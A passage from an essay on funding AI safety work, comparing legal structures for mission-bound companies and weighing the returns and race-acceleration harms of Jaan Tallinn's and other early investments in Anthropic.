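| PRI | The charitable use of one foundation's money | The foundation, through its contract; the tax authority, against the foundation | The contract has no remedy, or the company repays the money and changes course |
| PBC | Directors' freedom to consider a public purpose | Shareholders with enough shares | The directors balance badly, or shareholders drop the purpose |
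| Capped return | Profits above the cap | Whoever is entitled to the excess | The parties renegotiate, or returns never reach the cap |
| Charity-held shares | The charity's income, and control if it has enough votes | The charity's trustees | The trustees don't act, or others outvote them |

These forms help little until safety and profit conflict. Variant points out that Anthropic could easily follow its mission when it called for a way to slow AI development in June 2026, because a slowdown would also have held back its competitors. A better test would be a decision that cost the company a large contract.

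Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind will consider a company only if its work has a clear charitable purpose, and it doesn't expect to fund any for-profit that isn't a PBC. Coefficient Giving warns that funding companies takes extra time, and offers to pass the best proposals it turns down to investors who care about safety. This is sensible because it leaves charitable money for work that investors won't pay for. But PBC status alone gives a grantmaker no way to enforce the charitable purpose. If a company spent a $2m Tailwind grant on a monitoring tool and then sold itself to an AI developer, Coefficient Giving would have a say in the sale or a share of the price only if the grant agreement provided for it. Before paying, a funder can ask for terms such as a promise to publish the tool or a small stake for a charity.

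### Early stakes in Anthropic

The most profitable investments by people worried about AI were in Anthropic, which builds it. Jaan Tallinn led the company's $124m funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz also took part. Reports differ on whether the company was valued at $461m or $623m at the time. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* says Tallinn reportedly didn't expect to make a profit.

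Tallinn invested again in 2022, bringing his total to about $60m. His stake was worth $15.6 billion at the price of the November 2026 listing, or 260 times what he put in, according to Forbes estimates in CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*. That is about 450 times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to AI safety in 2025. If his return had been capped at 100 times his investment, as in OpenAI's old structure, Tallinn would have kept $6 billion and a charity would have received the other $9.6 billion.

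A return this large largely determines the rule's result. Suppose only half of the gain goes to AI safety, and each dollar is by then worth only a twentieth of a dollar in 2021. The return is still worth 0.05 × 130 = 6.5 per dollar invested. The investment would be worse than a grant only if k were below −5.5, meaning that Tallinn's $60m did more harm than $330m of grants could have prevented. Anthropic is now one of the largest AI developers, so if the early money brought dangerous AI even slightly closer, the harm could easily exceed that threshold.

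Tallinn had put over $100m into more than 100 start-ups by 2023, and someone who copied his approach in 2021 could not have known which of them would produce the 260-fold return. The money also hasn't reached many grantees yet, and he still faces restrictions on selling his shares. He has said that investing and giving away the proceeds doesn't work well if powerful AI arrives very soon.

Other early investments did even less for safety. Fortune (2025) reports that FTX put $500 million into Anthropic and that its estate sold shares for $884 million in 2024 to repay customers. The investment made a profit, but m in the rule was zero because none of the proceeds went to AI safety. Moskovitz and his wife moved a $500 million stake into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki, so at least that stake has to go to charity.

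Tallinn also wanted influence. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, he said he invested to "displace money that doesn't care". He argued for giving a seat on Anthropic's board to Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who he thought would represent his worries well, instead of taking one himself. Tallinn had earlier served on the board of DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014.

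By April 2023 Tallinn thought the plan had failed. Anthropic and other laboratories he had funded wouldn't sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI research, though Anthropic said it never signs petitions. Tallinn still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious developer, and noted that it had held back its chatbot Claude because of safety concerns. It's unclear whether his investment influenced that decision, since Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety and might have waited anyway. FTX's shares in Anthropic carried no votes. Tallinn now owns a little over 1% of the company, while Amazon and Google together own 28%, so his influence depends on whether its leaders want to listen to him.

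Tallinn has never denied the risk of speeding up the race. He told Semafor that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that creating another developer was also "proliferation". His main defence is that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have found ordinary venture capital without him. But according to a summary in Podcast Digest's *The Early Days of Anthropic*, the investor Anj Midha said in an interview that 21 of 22 venture firms turned the company down because they didn't know what GPT-3 was. Both men have reasons to prefer their own version, since Tallinn looks less responsible if others would have invested, and Midha, who did invest, looks wiser if almost nobody else would.

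The disagreement affects how much credit investors deserve as well as how much blame. If Tallinn is right, his money didn't speed up the race much, but he also can't take much credit for Anthropic's safety research. If Midha is right, early investors may deserve both credit for the research and blame for the extra competition. Supporters of the investment can't fairly assume that Tallinn is right about the harm and Midha is right about the benefits. Tallinn also believes that the founders wanted investors who wouldn't press them for quick profits. If so, his money may have changed how Anthropic began, even if the company would have existed without it.

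An investment can also make a company look more respectable. Tallinn accepts that approval from safety-minded investors may have helped Anthropic recruit, and says this made him hesitate. Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI risk, declined a chance to invest because he didn't want to signal approval or become biased in the company's favour.

A donor who wanted to repeat Tallinn's investment today would find it much harder to argue that the money is needed. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) reports that The Economist counted 29 new AI laboratories that had raised $23 billion between them in two years. One of them, Safe Superintelligence, says that a safe superintelligence is its only product, and has raised about $8 billion. A donor's $10m would add about 0.1% to that, but could instead pay for five of Tailwind's largest pre-seed grants.
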